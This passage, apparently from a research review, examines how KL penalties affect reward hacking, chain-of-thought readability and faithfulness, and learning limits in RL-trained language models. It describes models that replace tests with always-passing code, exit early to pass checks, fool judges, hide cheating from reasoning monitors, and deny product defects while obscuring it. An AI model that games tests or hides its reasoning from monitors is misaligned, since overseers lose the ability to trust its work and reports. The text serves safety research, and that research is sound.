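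If the set contains the true description of the person, which is very likely when the set is large enough, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A learner within a given KL divergence of this imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the person, which is not true of an ordinary imitator. Requests for help also become rare over time.

Nobody has built such an imitator for a language model, because the exact method requires too much computation. Several models that must agree might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic. The method also requires someone to be available to help, and staying close to what people do could limit what a very capable system achieves.

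*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes making the agent cautious instead. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it is designed to believe that a large negative reward is possible. Once it has consistently received high rewards, it has much to lose from trying an untested scheme. It also hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected reward falls too low.

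### Rare but enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that the penalty can also fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose the reference gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that such rewards are always errors. A learner could produce one of these responses once in every t attempts and otherwise act like the reference. This would add at least about 1 point to its average reward without improving its work. Its KL divergence from the reference would be about 0.013 nats with t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 nats with t = 1,000,000. The divergence approaches zero as t grows, so even a very strong penalty on it can't prevent this.

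If the probability of such a reward is instead e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 1 nat for any large t. The paper proves that if errors are light-tailed like these and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the best policy without limit.

Tests of two open reward models mostly found light tails. In one test, the researchers searched for token strings that one of the models scored unusually highly. A learner that used the best string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, with a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. The catastrophic case may therefore be uncommon with current reward models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

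Light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that, in practice, responses the reward model overrates also tend to be worse. The judge experiment shows that reward hacking doesn't require extreme scores, since models learned to fool a judge that could give at most 5 points for correctness.

### Shortcuts that the reference allows

A penalized model can also get worse when the reward is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for correct answers. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on competition problems outside the training data peaked and then fell. The researchers distinguish this from ordinary reward hacking because the reward measured the right thing. The model had settled on methods that worked on its training problems but didn't generalize.

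The researchers returned to the best version of the model, made it the reference, and continued training with different values of β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell, but later. With β at 1, accuracy didn't fall, but the model stopped improving.

A moderate penalty can fail. Suppose the reference solves a type of problem with a shortcut 60% of the time and a more general method 40% of the time. If the learner starts using the shortcut 99.9% of the time, its reverse KL divergence is only 0.50 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.05, so the change increases the learner's total reward if it raises the success rate on training problems by more than 5 percentage points. The forward KL divergence, which measures how much of the reference's behavior the learner has lost, is much larger at 2.1 nats. In the experiments,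 raising β also reduced the reverse divergence much faster than the forward one.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to reverse KL's tendency to favor a single mode. But a strong enough penalty prevented the collapse, which fits GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the outcome depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in coding models. A model trained without regularization learned to replace the tests for its code with a function that always passed. With one system prompt, 49.8% of its responses did this and also gave a wrong solution. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating but kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost.

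Huang and colleagues replaced the penalty with examples. For each problem, they combined the learner's attempts with one correct solution from the reference, so that training continued to reward methods the learner might otherwise abandon. They also trained a weighted mixture of the learner and the reference instead of the learner alone, and updated the reference from time to time.

Accuracy on the competition problems rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. The researchers had used those problems to choose the best version of the model, which could inflate the gain, but accuracy also rose from 15.2% to 18.1% on the following year's problems. Adding the reference's solutions without the mixture kept training stable but produced smaller gains. With the mixture alone, accuracy improved at first but eventually collapsed.

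## Does a KL penalty keep a model's reasoning readable and faithful?

A KL penalty pulls a model's written reasoning toward the reference model's way of writing. This should help keep the reasoning readable, although few experiments have tested it directly. The penalty doesn't make the reasoning faithful. In one set of experiments, models that learned to cheat on coding problems were more likely to leave the cheating out of their reasoning if they had trained with a KL penalty.

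### Why written reasoning might drift

A chain of thought is the series of steps that a language model writes before its answer. Developers can have a monitor, usually another language model, read these steps and flag signs of misbehavior.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. On hard tasks, current models need the text as working memory, because the network can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something down. On easier tasks, models often write out their plans anyway. People can usually read this text because the models first learned to predict human writing.

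The paper warns that this may not last. In RLHF, people wrote or judged nearly all the data that shaped a model. Training that rewards only correct final answers lacks this human influence, so it may give a model no incentive to keep its reasoning in ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller's experiments fit this concern. After such training, two of their three small models wrote solutions that were harder to follow. A KL penalty could provide an incentive to keep the reasoning in ordinary language.

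### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language-consistency reward

The best-known case of drift in written reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, created it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first training it on worked examples. They rewarded correct answers and the required format, and placed no other constraint on the reasoning. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

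R1-Zero did train with a KL penalty, but β was only 0.001. By the formula for the best penalized policy, a reward advantage of about 0.02 points is enough to overcome a billion-to-one preference in the reference. This is only a rough guide, because the algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers. The researchers also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so any language mixing the model had picked up by each replacement became part of the new reference.

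The original reference may not have discouraged language mixing much either. Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to the pretrained model, which had learned from several languages, especially English and Chinese. R1-Zero therefore shows that a KL term doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, but its training didn't test a stronger penalty toward a fixed, single-language reference.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning, equal to

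number of words in the target language / total number of words in the reasoning.

The language reward gives the model an extra 0.9 points if 90 of 100 words are in the target language. The KL penalty and the schedule for replacing the reference model stayed the same. Guo and colleagues report that this reward slightly reduced performance, which they accepted because people preferred the more readable text.

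Training on the examples caused a larger but temporary drop in performance. An intermediate version of R1 scored 59.0% on AIME, and the researchers attribute the low score to the small number of examples. After reinforcement learning with the language reward, the score recovered to 74.0%, and the final model reached 79.8%. These figures reflect several changes, so they don't measure the effect of the language reward alone.

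The reward depends only on which language each word belongs to. A paragraph of English nonsense would get the maximum reward, and so would a clear explanation unrelated to the answer.

### How common is unreadable reasoning?

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose reported a more serious problem. Among 14 models, the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and cutting it off once it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the illegible text was useful.

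The results for R1 depended on which company hosted the model. In 2026, another researcher reran Jose's code through a different host, using the same 100 science questions and collecting three responses to each. A language model again scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| Result for R1 | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
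| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The researcher found no gibberish in the new responses. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's answers. The first host most likely ran a damaged or badly configured copy of R1.

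Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. He also acknowledged that the judge had given high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was merely hard to follow. But he argued that unreadable text could still help a model, even if readable text would help it more. The rerun covered only R1, so it doesn't settle the results for the other models. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes similar difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and discusses the limits of using language models as judges.

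### The dispute over o3

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined versions of the model from capabilities training, before any safety training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it. The researchers had to read many transcripts to notice this, because the words are ordinary English. Researchers had earlier seen the same kind of semantic drift in dialogue agents.

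The released version of o3 also wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which received a lot of attention. According to a researcher who worked on the study, such repetition came mostly from the later safety training. The changes in word meaning had appeared before that training.

Researchers disagree about whether other models would drift in the same way. Some argue that changes in meaning are the normal result of rewarding only answers, and that models with clear reasoning probably had extra training on the reasoning itself. Others point out that many models from other companies, including more capable ones, write much more ordinary English than o3. They think o3's style came from a poor starting point or flaws in training. Companies publish too little about their training to settle the question.

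Some of what looks like a private language in a model's reasoning is just an imitation of human notes. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg" while solving puzzles about animals, although "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two. Pressure to use fewer tokens would not explain this, but people often shorten words this way when taking notes.

Later OpenAI models have not improved on every measure. GPT-5.3-Codex used non-Latin characters in 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The non-Latin words often made sense in context, so a bilingual reader might still be able to follow the reasoning.

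A KL penalty would probably make new meanings harder to establish, but not impossible. If a model first writes "watchers" where the reference model would be more likely to write "graders", it incurs a penalty. Once the word has appeared several times, the reference model also assigns it a higher probability, so each further use adds little to the penalty. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment benefited from the same effect.

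### When the penalty makes reasoning less faithful

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported a preliminary investigation of reward hacking in coding. They gave models problems so hard that the models solved fewer than 2% of them before training. The software that checked the solutions had three known weaknesses. For example, a program could appear to pass by exiting early. The instructions described the weaknesses but told the models not to exploit them. The models earned a reward for passing the tests and a smaller one for writing their reasoning in the required format.

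The models learned to cheat anyway. The researchers called a response unfaithful if its reasoning didn't match its code, for example if the model wrote about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat. They trained Olmo-3-32B, an open model, with three random seeds, and its reasoning was consistently less faithful with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 than without one. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the share of unfaithful responses was already high without the penalty and rose to nearly 100% with it.

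The solution for the best penalized policy helps explain this result. Suppose the reference model behaves as follows on one of these problems:

| Reasoning | Probability of this reasoning | Probability of then cheating | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the cheat | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Describes an honest attempt | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Cheating earns the same reward whether the model describes the cheat in its reasoning or writes honest-looking reasoning first, so the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two. In the reference model, honest-looking reasoning followed by a cheat is 20 times more likely than a described cheat, so about 95% of the trained model's cheating is unfaithful. The KL penalties for the two differ by only β · ln 20 = 0.06 points, while passing the tests earned 4 points. But this difference can determine how the model writes,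 because the test reward is the same for both.

The result reverses if the model can rarely cheat without first planning it in writing. If the reference model cheats after honest-looking reasoning only once in 100,000 times, a described cheat becomes 50 times more likely than an undescribed one. Golechha and colleagues similarly expect reasoning to stay faithful when a model needs it to find the exploit, because the reward then encourages the model to write about the exploit. They also tested three models from Anthropic and OpenAI on tasks with known exploits, and the models could almost always find the exploits without written reasoning.

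Their measurements fit this account. The KL divergence of the reasoning was much lower in an unfaithful model than in one they had rewarded for faithfulness. Another researcher tested a checkpoint the team had released by deleting all of its reasoning, and all 20 responses still cheated. The model could no longer make a serious attempt at the problem, so it had needed the reasoning to write a solution but not to cheat.

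### Possible remedies and their limits

Golechha and colleagues next applied the KL penalty only to the code, not to the reasoning. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. In the example above, an output-only penalty should favor faithful reasoning, because cheating is much more probable under the reference model after the reasoning has described the cheat. The penalty may have failed to solve the problem partly because it was in the loss. As Shah and colleagues explain, a penalty in the loss doesn't account for how often the model writes each response, so a penalty on the code wouldn't directly reward reasoning that makes the code more probable under the reference model.

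In another run, the researchers kept the full KL penalty but subtracted 0.5 points whenever a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became faithful, even though the reward for cheating was much larger. But the same judge was also the monitor, and they caution that a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more faithful in other ways.

On tests unrelated to the coding exploits, both models that described their cheating showed significantly more misaligned behavior than the model that left it out. One was trained without a KL penalty, and the other with a penalty and a reward for faithfulness. Since the second model also had the KL penalty, the penalty's general restraint can't explain the difference. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons about cheating may learn a more general tendency, while one that cheats without reasoning may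 only memorize a few tricks. If so, a model that is easier to monitor could also be more dangerous.

The researchers don't know how often this happens outside their experiments. They used three simple hacks that worked on every problem, and it is unclear which leading developers still use a KL penalty in training. More capable models might also be more faithful to begin with. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models showed a different pattern after training. They wrote two passages of reasoning in a row, one of which described the hack. The researchers also say that explaining the mechanism clearly would take further experiments.

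Some developers say they avoid training a model's reasoning directly, so that monitors can rely on it. Golechha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty on the reasoning counts as direct training, and that developers should report it.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a KL penalty

Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models without a KL term and rewarded them for something other than what the instructions requested. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the model earned a reward only for exceeding it. In another, the model compared two responses that people liked equally and earned more for favoring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model wrote code and earned a reward only if the code passed some tests and failed others.

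For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with rewards that matched the instructions. Those copies broke the intended rules in 5% of responses on average, compared with 87% for the copies trained with the wrong rewards. A monitor that read the wrongly rewarded copies' reasoning flagged only 18% of their violations. In the word-limit task, some responses were three times the allowed length, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit.

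Yan and Hewitt suggest that models tend to reason about whatever is in the prompt, even when training has taught them to do something else. This could help explain why the unpenalized Olmo models were more faithful, since their prompts described the hacks, while the prompts in Yan and Hewitt's experiments described only the intended task.

The remedy they tested builds on this idea. They collected responses that had received high and low rewards, and asked a language model to guess what was being rewarded. They kept whichever of its descriptions most helped an untrained model earn reward, and included it in the prompts during training. The models began to discuss the actual reward, with reasoning such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability improved by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Developers don't need to know in advance what is wrong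 with the reward, but the method depends on the language model finding a useful description.

### Measuring whether reasoning is useful to a reader

Readability is difficult to measure because researchers use the word for different things. A judge can score whether sentences make sense, but a clear text may still leave out steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore tested whether weaker models could use a stronger model's reasoning. They gave two small models progressively longer portions of it and measured how often the small models then reached the correct answer. A 10-step solution that helps only at the last step scores worse than one that helps from the third step onward.

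The test covered more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models in mathematics, science and logic. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th in how much its reasoning helped weaker models. Across the models, accuracy and this measure of legibility had a weak negative correlation (−0.39). There were clear exceptions, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third in accuracy and first in legibility. The measure helped predict how well weak monitors could check mathematical and logical reasoning, but was less useful when the reasoning depended on facts.

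Even a complete and readable explanation doesn't show which steps influenced the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured this influence by stopping a model after each step of its reasoning, generating 50 continuations, and calculating the share that reached the model's original answer. A step had a large influence if it raised this share from, say, 50% to 90%, and no measurable influence if the share stayed the same.

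In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two remarks looked equally important. The first didn't change its chance of reaching the final answer. The second led it to find a misplaced point and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible result. Training a model specifically for this task helped a lot with incorrect answers but only a little with correct ones.

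When Du and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-1.7B in its longer reasoning mode, 61% of its responses were already likely to end correctly at the first step, which left little for the later reasoning to change. Those later steps could be readable and correct without being necessary, and a KL penalty can't distinguish them from necessary ones.

### Anchoring what the reasoning means

A newer method keeps a reference model but changes what it restrains. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning provides information about its output that the prompt alone does not. For each prompt, they sample several pairs of reasoning and output. They then calculate

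ln[probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability of that output after all the sampled reasoning],

and divide the result by the length of the output.

Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.8 after one passage of reasoning and with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the first passage's reward for the cheating output is ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 before the division. If the model were equally likely to cheat after every passage, the reward would be zero, because reading the reasoning would not help anyone predict the cheating.

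This reward alone could encourage a private code. A model might learn to write "blue" before cheating and "green" before answering honestly, which would be very informative to anyone who knew the code. To discourage this, the researchers let the model change its reasoning freely but penalize it when its output after a given piece of reasoning moves away from what the reference model would produce after the same reasoning. They measure this distance with the χ² divergence instead of KL.

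They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained to cheat on coding problems while evading a monitor. Cheating meant passing the tests the model could see but failing hidden ones.

| Further training | Responses that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheats the monitor flags | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward with the anchor | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
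| Information reward without the anchor | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The anchored version produced by far the most correct solutions and kept false alarms rare, although the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats. Longer reasoning alone did little to help the monitor. Most of the improvement in the code came from changes in the model's reasoning. Given the new reasoning, the starting model would also have written correct code.

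The anchor was less helpful when the reference was deceptive. In a customer-support experiment, a model had learned to deny product defects and to obscure this in its reasoning. After new training with the anchor, it denied the defect in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of these denials, up from 39.5%. Without the anchor, the model disclosed every defect, so the anchor had preserved some of the behavior that training was supposed to remove.

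Anwar and colleagues don't yet know whether these gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade a monitor. Informative reasoning can also still be hard for people to read, because the reward measures information and not clarity. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring for safety. But that control may be growing. According to Anwar and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Argon usually writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when instructed.

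## Does a fixed reference limit what a model can learn?

A strong penalty for drifting from a fixed reference limits what a model can learn, and several developers have dropped the penalty to speed up training. Learning is still limited without the penalty, because models trained by reinforcement learning learn only from answers they happen to produce. They mostly become more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, and learning from their own answers also keeps them fairly close to their starting point.

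### How a penalty creates a limit

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, and the reference answers a question correctly with probability p. The best penalized policy multiplies the weight of every correct answer by e^(1/β), so its probability of success, q, satisfies

q / (1 − q) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p).

The penalty therefore caps how much the odds of success can improve. When q is close to p, a small increase in q adds almost nothing to the divergence. Each further increase adds more than the last, and the best policy is at the point where one more percentage point of success would add as much to the penalty as to the reward.

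| Reference's success rate | Best policy with β = 0.5 | Best policy with β = 0.1 | Best policy with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0007% | 2% | 99.8% |

With β = 0.5, the penalty rules out large gains on questions the reference rarely gets right. With β = 0.05, the model could learn to reliably answer a question that the reference gets right once in a million attempts. But if the model tries that question 32 times per round, it has only about a 1 in 31,000 chance in each round of producing a correct answer for the reward to reinforce, with or without a penalty.

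In a run of limited length, a penalty can also slow learning by pulling back changes that the reward has only begun to support.

### A few decisive words

A KL penalty applies to every word a model writes, including the few where it has to change what it usually writes. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied this with a small, 85-million-parameter language model. They taught it to write out each step when adding numbers of up to N digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers, rewarding it only if the final sum was correct.

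The model still got most of the steps right on longer numbers. Its failures came from a few "critical tokens", where it tended to treat a number as shorter than it was. For example, it might close a bracket after the seventh digit when it should have written a comma and copied the eighth. Whenever it got one of these tokens wrong, the final answer was wrong. The original model was much less certain about these tokens than about the rest of its output.

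The researchers used this uncertainty to relax the penalty. They multiplied each token's penalty by the reference's certainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised to a high power. With a power of 150, a token keeps 86% of its penalty when the reference's certainty is 0.999, but less than a billionth when it is 0.87.

They tested this on a model that had learned to add seven-digit numbers and now had to add eight-digit ones. With the standard penalty, its probability of writing the correct critical token often rose and then fell back toward its original level. With the relaxed penalty, the probability rose and stayed high, and the model solved more problems.

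The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a larger comparison with nine runs per setting, the relaxed penalty only slightly outperformed the standard one, with wide margins of error. The penalty coefficient was 5, far above the 0.05 or 0.001 in the language-model recipes described earlier, although differences between the algorithms make these values hard to compare. The results also give little support for dropping the penalty. Performance fell sharply with a power of 10,000, which removes nearly all of the penalty even from a token with a certainty of 0.999.

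### What developers do now

Many developers of open models no longer use the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) cites *DAPO*, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, among the works that recommend removing it to improve performance. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no reference model. DeepSeek-R1 kept only a very weak penalty. Closed developers mostly don't disclose whether they use one.

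*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained open models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, with the KL penalty set to zero. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such tasks. Its accuracy on AIME mathematics problems, when given access to a terminal, also rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, so training without an anchor had not narrowed the model to the tasks it practiced.

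Training was fragile, however, and runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. Lambert, who worked on the project, reports that a small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out. Instead, they stabilized training by calculating the model's final layer more precisely, sampling 32 attempts at each task rather than 8, and making the simulated computers more reliable. With fewer faults in the simulated computers, a run that would have collapsed at 300 updates could train smoothly to 1,000.

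The length of the tasks may explain why even a small penalty was harmful. A model could write up to 65,536 tokens on one task. If it diverges from the reference by an average of only 0.01 nats per token, the total over 10,000 tokens is 100 nats. With β = 0.01, a penalty on that total would cancel a full point of reward. Many of these small differences may be side effects of training that don't help the model solve the task.

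Removing the penalty doesn't always help. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that models learning to answer questions about the layout of a scene collapsed easily without a penalty, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. According to the formula for the best policy, a β that small barely restricts the model, so the benefit probably came from steadier training. On other problems with sound rewards, the penalty does harm, as it did for the smallest model in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

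Lambert links the penalty's decline to the change in rewards, since an automatic check of an answer is much harder to exploit than a reward model. Such checks can still be weak. When Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to review their original 14,601 tasks, it flagged 76% as having tests that a model could pass without fully completing the task.

They repaired or removed the faulty tasks and trained again. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 29.6% after training on the corrected tasks and 27.3% after training on the originals. The gap was wider on an easier version of the benchmark (65.6% and 59.8%). They suspect that the weak tests had encouraged shortcuts.

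The final model still took some shortcuts. In one test, it had to recover a secret key by analyzing a cipher, but it imported the key from the program's internals instead. In its reasoning, the model called this cheating, but it submitted the answer anyway. No matching run used a penalty, so it isn't clear whether a penalty would have prevented this.

### Does removing the penalty remove the limit?

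Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy without enabling it to solve questions it couldn't solve before. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. They gave each model from 256 to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test, and counted a question as solvable if at least one attempt was correct.

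| Model | Questions solved both before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

For all eight models in the study, the questions they could no longer solve after training outnumbered those they could newly solve, even though training made correct answers more likely on a single attempt. In one set of graph-coloring puzzles, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the original and trained models both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. In a puzzle about counting animals' legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the original model solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained model solved 30%.

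These results don't isolate the effect of a fixed reference. The ProRL models, for instance, were trained with a KL penalty and periodic reference resets. The closest thing to a test without an anchor comes from Wu and colleagues' DAPO runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with either DAPO or supervised imitation of solutions, then gave each version 256 attempts per question.

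| Test | Questions gained with DAPO | Lost with DAPO | Gained with imitation | Lost with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 2 |
| Minerva | 12 | 34 | 28 | 18 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 | 61 | 49 | 25 |

On Minerva, the DAPO version scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but lower with 256 attempts (55.2% against 66.9%). On two small sets of AIME problems, DAPO gained slightly more questions than it lost. Imitation did not reduce the number of questions solved on any of the six tests, so this model could have learned more from the same problems. The difference is probably that imitation gave the model solutions it would rarely or never have written itself.

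The losses can grow with more training. In another DAPO run, a smaller model had gained 13 OlympiadBench questions and lost 22 after 30 updates. After 300 updates, it had gained 5 and lost 61. Training makes the most successful methods more common, which leaves fewer attempts for methods that work only on unusual problems.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. ProRL argues that it does so if training is long enough. Wu and colleagues found three kinds of puzzles on which a ProRL model outperformed the original at every number of attempts they tried. About a tenth of the questions OLMo-2-1B could solve after training were ones it could not solve before. The improvement in TMAX is harder to interpret, because success rates per attempt don't show whether the original model could have solved the same tasks with many more tries.

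Counting any success in hundreds or thousands of attempts could make the original models look more capable than they are. Many of the tests check only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a lucky guess, and a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to guess correctly. Wu and colleagues also compared whole training recipes, and they note that identifying which part causes the losses would require experiments that change one part at a time. The models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, so the results don't establish a limit for much larger models or longer training.

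### What a model forgets without an anchor

Reinforcement learning causes little forgetting even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some versions learned by imitation and others by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. When the two kinds were equally good at the new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability on unrelated tests.

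Forgetting followed the KL divergence from the original model, but the R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from a small image experiment. In it, a network learned to tell even digits from odd ones while the researchers tracked how well it still recognized clothing. The size of the change in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well there (R² of 0.34 to 0.58). In the language-model experiments, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71, a looser but still substantial fit.

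Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways that might explain this. The model learns from its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these by testing two more algorithms on the science questions. One trained the model only on its own correct answers and preserved earlier abilities about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. The other used both right and wrong answers from outside sources and caused about as much forgetting as imitation. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the source of the answers.

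Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, one correct answer 30% of the time and another correct answer 10% of the time. If training keeps only the model's own correct answers, their probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the new policy is 0.92 nats from the original. If the model instead imitates examples that always use the second correct answer, it is also always right but ends up 2.30 nats from the original.

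Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. A KL penalty would also select this policy as β approaches zero, so in theory removing a tiny penalty changes nothing. But real training uses a limited number of samples, so one of two equally good answers can become more common by chance, and without a penalty nothing restores the balance.

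In the image experiment, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the network least and trained it to imitate those. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the best way to avoid forgetting. The researchers don't know why divergence on a new task disrupts older abilities, and they haven't tested the largest models.

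A model can also lose safety-related behavior when developers train it for an unrelated task. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics or coding. They measured 15 kinds of behavior, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, agreeing too readily with users and accepting correction. Training by imitation changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning. About half of the changes from imitation were improvements.

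For two of the models, they added a KL penalty to the imitation training and varied its strength.

| β | Average change in score (percentage points) | Scores with a clear shift, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

A strong penalty cut the drift by half, while a weak one made little difference. The strong penalty also reversed some of the improvements, because it pulls a model back toward its old behavior, whether good or bad.

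All of the reinforcement learning in Elcock and colleagues' study used a penalty of β = 0.005, so the study can't show how much the penalty contributed to the smaller drift. Shenfeld and colleagues' runs suggest that a model learning from its own answers would have stayed close to its starting point even without the penalty. But their tests mostly covered knowledge and reasoning, and a model could keep those while becoming less likely to refuse a harmful request. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination of model, method and task only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

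### Why agent training limits a different distance

Developers of agents now mostly limit how far the policy they are updating can differ from the sampler, the policy that generated its training data. The two can differ partly because many systems save time by generating data with a slightly older copy of the model while they update the current one. Data generation and training also run on different software, which can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters.

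Long tasks make these differences more harmful. Lambert reports that in TMAX, training was stable when the model took fewer than five turns and became less stable beyond ten. A reinforcement learning update uses the sampler's answers to estimate how the current policy should change, so the estimate becomes unreliable when the sampler and the current policy assign very different probabilities to those answers.

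PPO limits the ratio of the learner's probability for a word to the sampler's, but this ratio can be a poor measure of how much the model's behavior has changed. If the sampler gives a word a probability of 0.00001 and the learner gives it 0.0001, the ratio is 10, far above the usual ceiling of 1.2, although the word remains extremely unlikely under both. If the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the ratio is only 1.19, but the model's behavior has changed much more.

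TMAX therefore uses Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which leaves a token out of the update when the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1. In the example, DPPO would keep the first word and drop the second. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and the Kimi models use related rules for dropping tokens.

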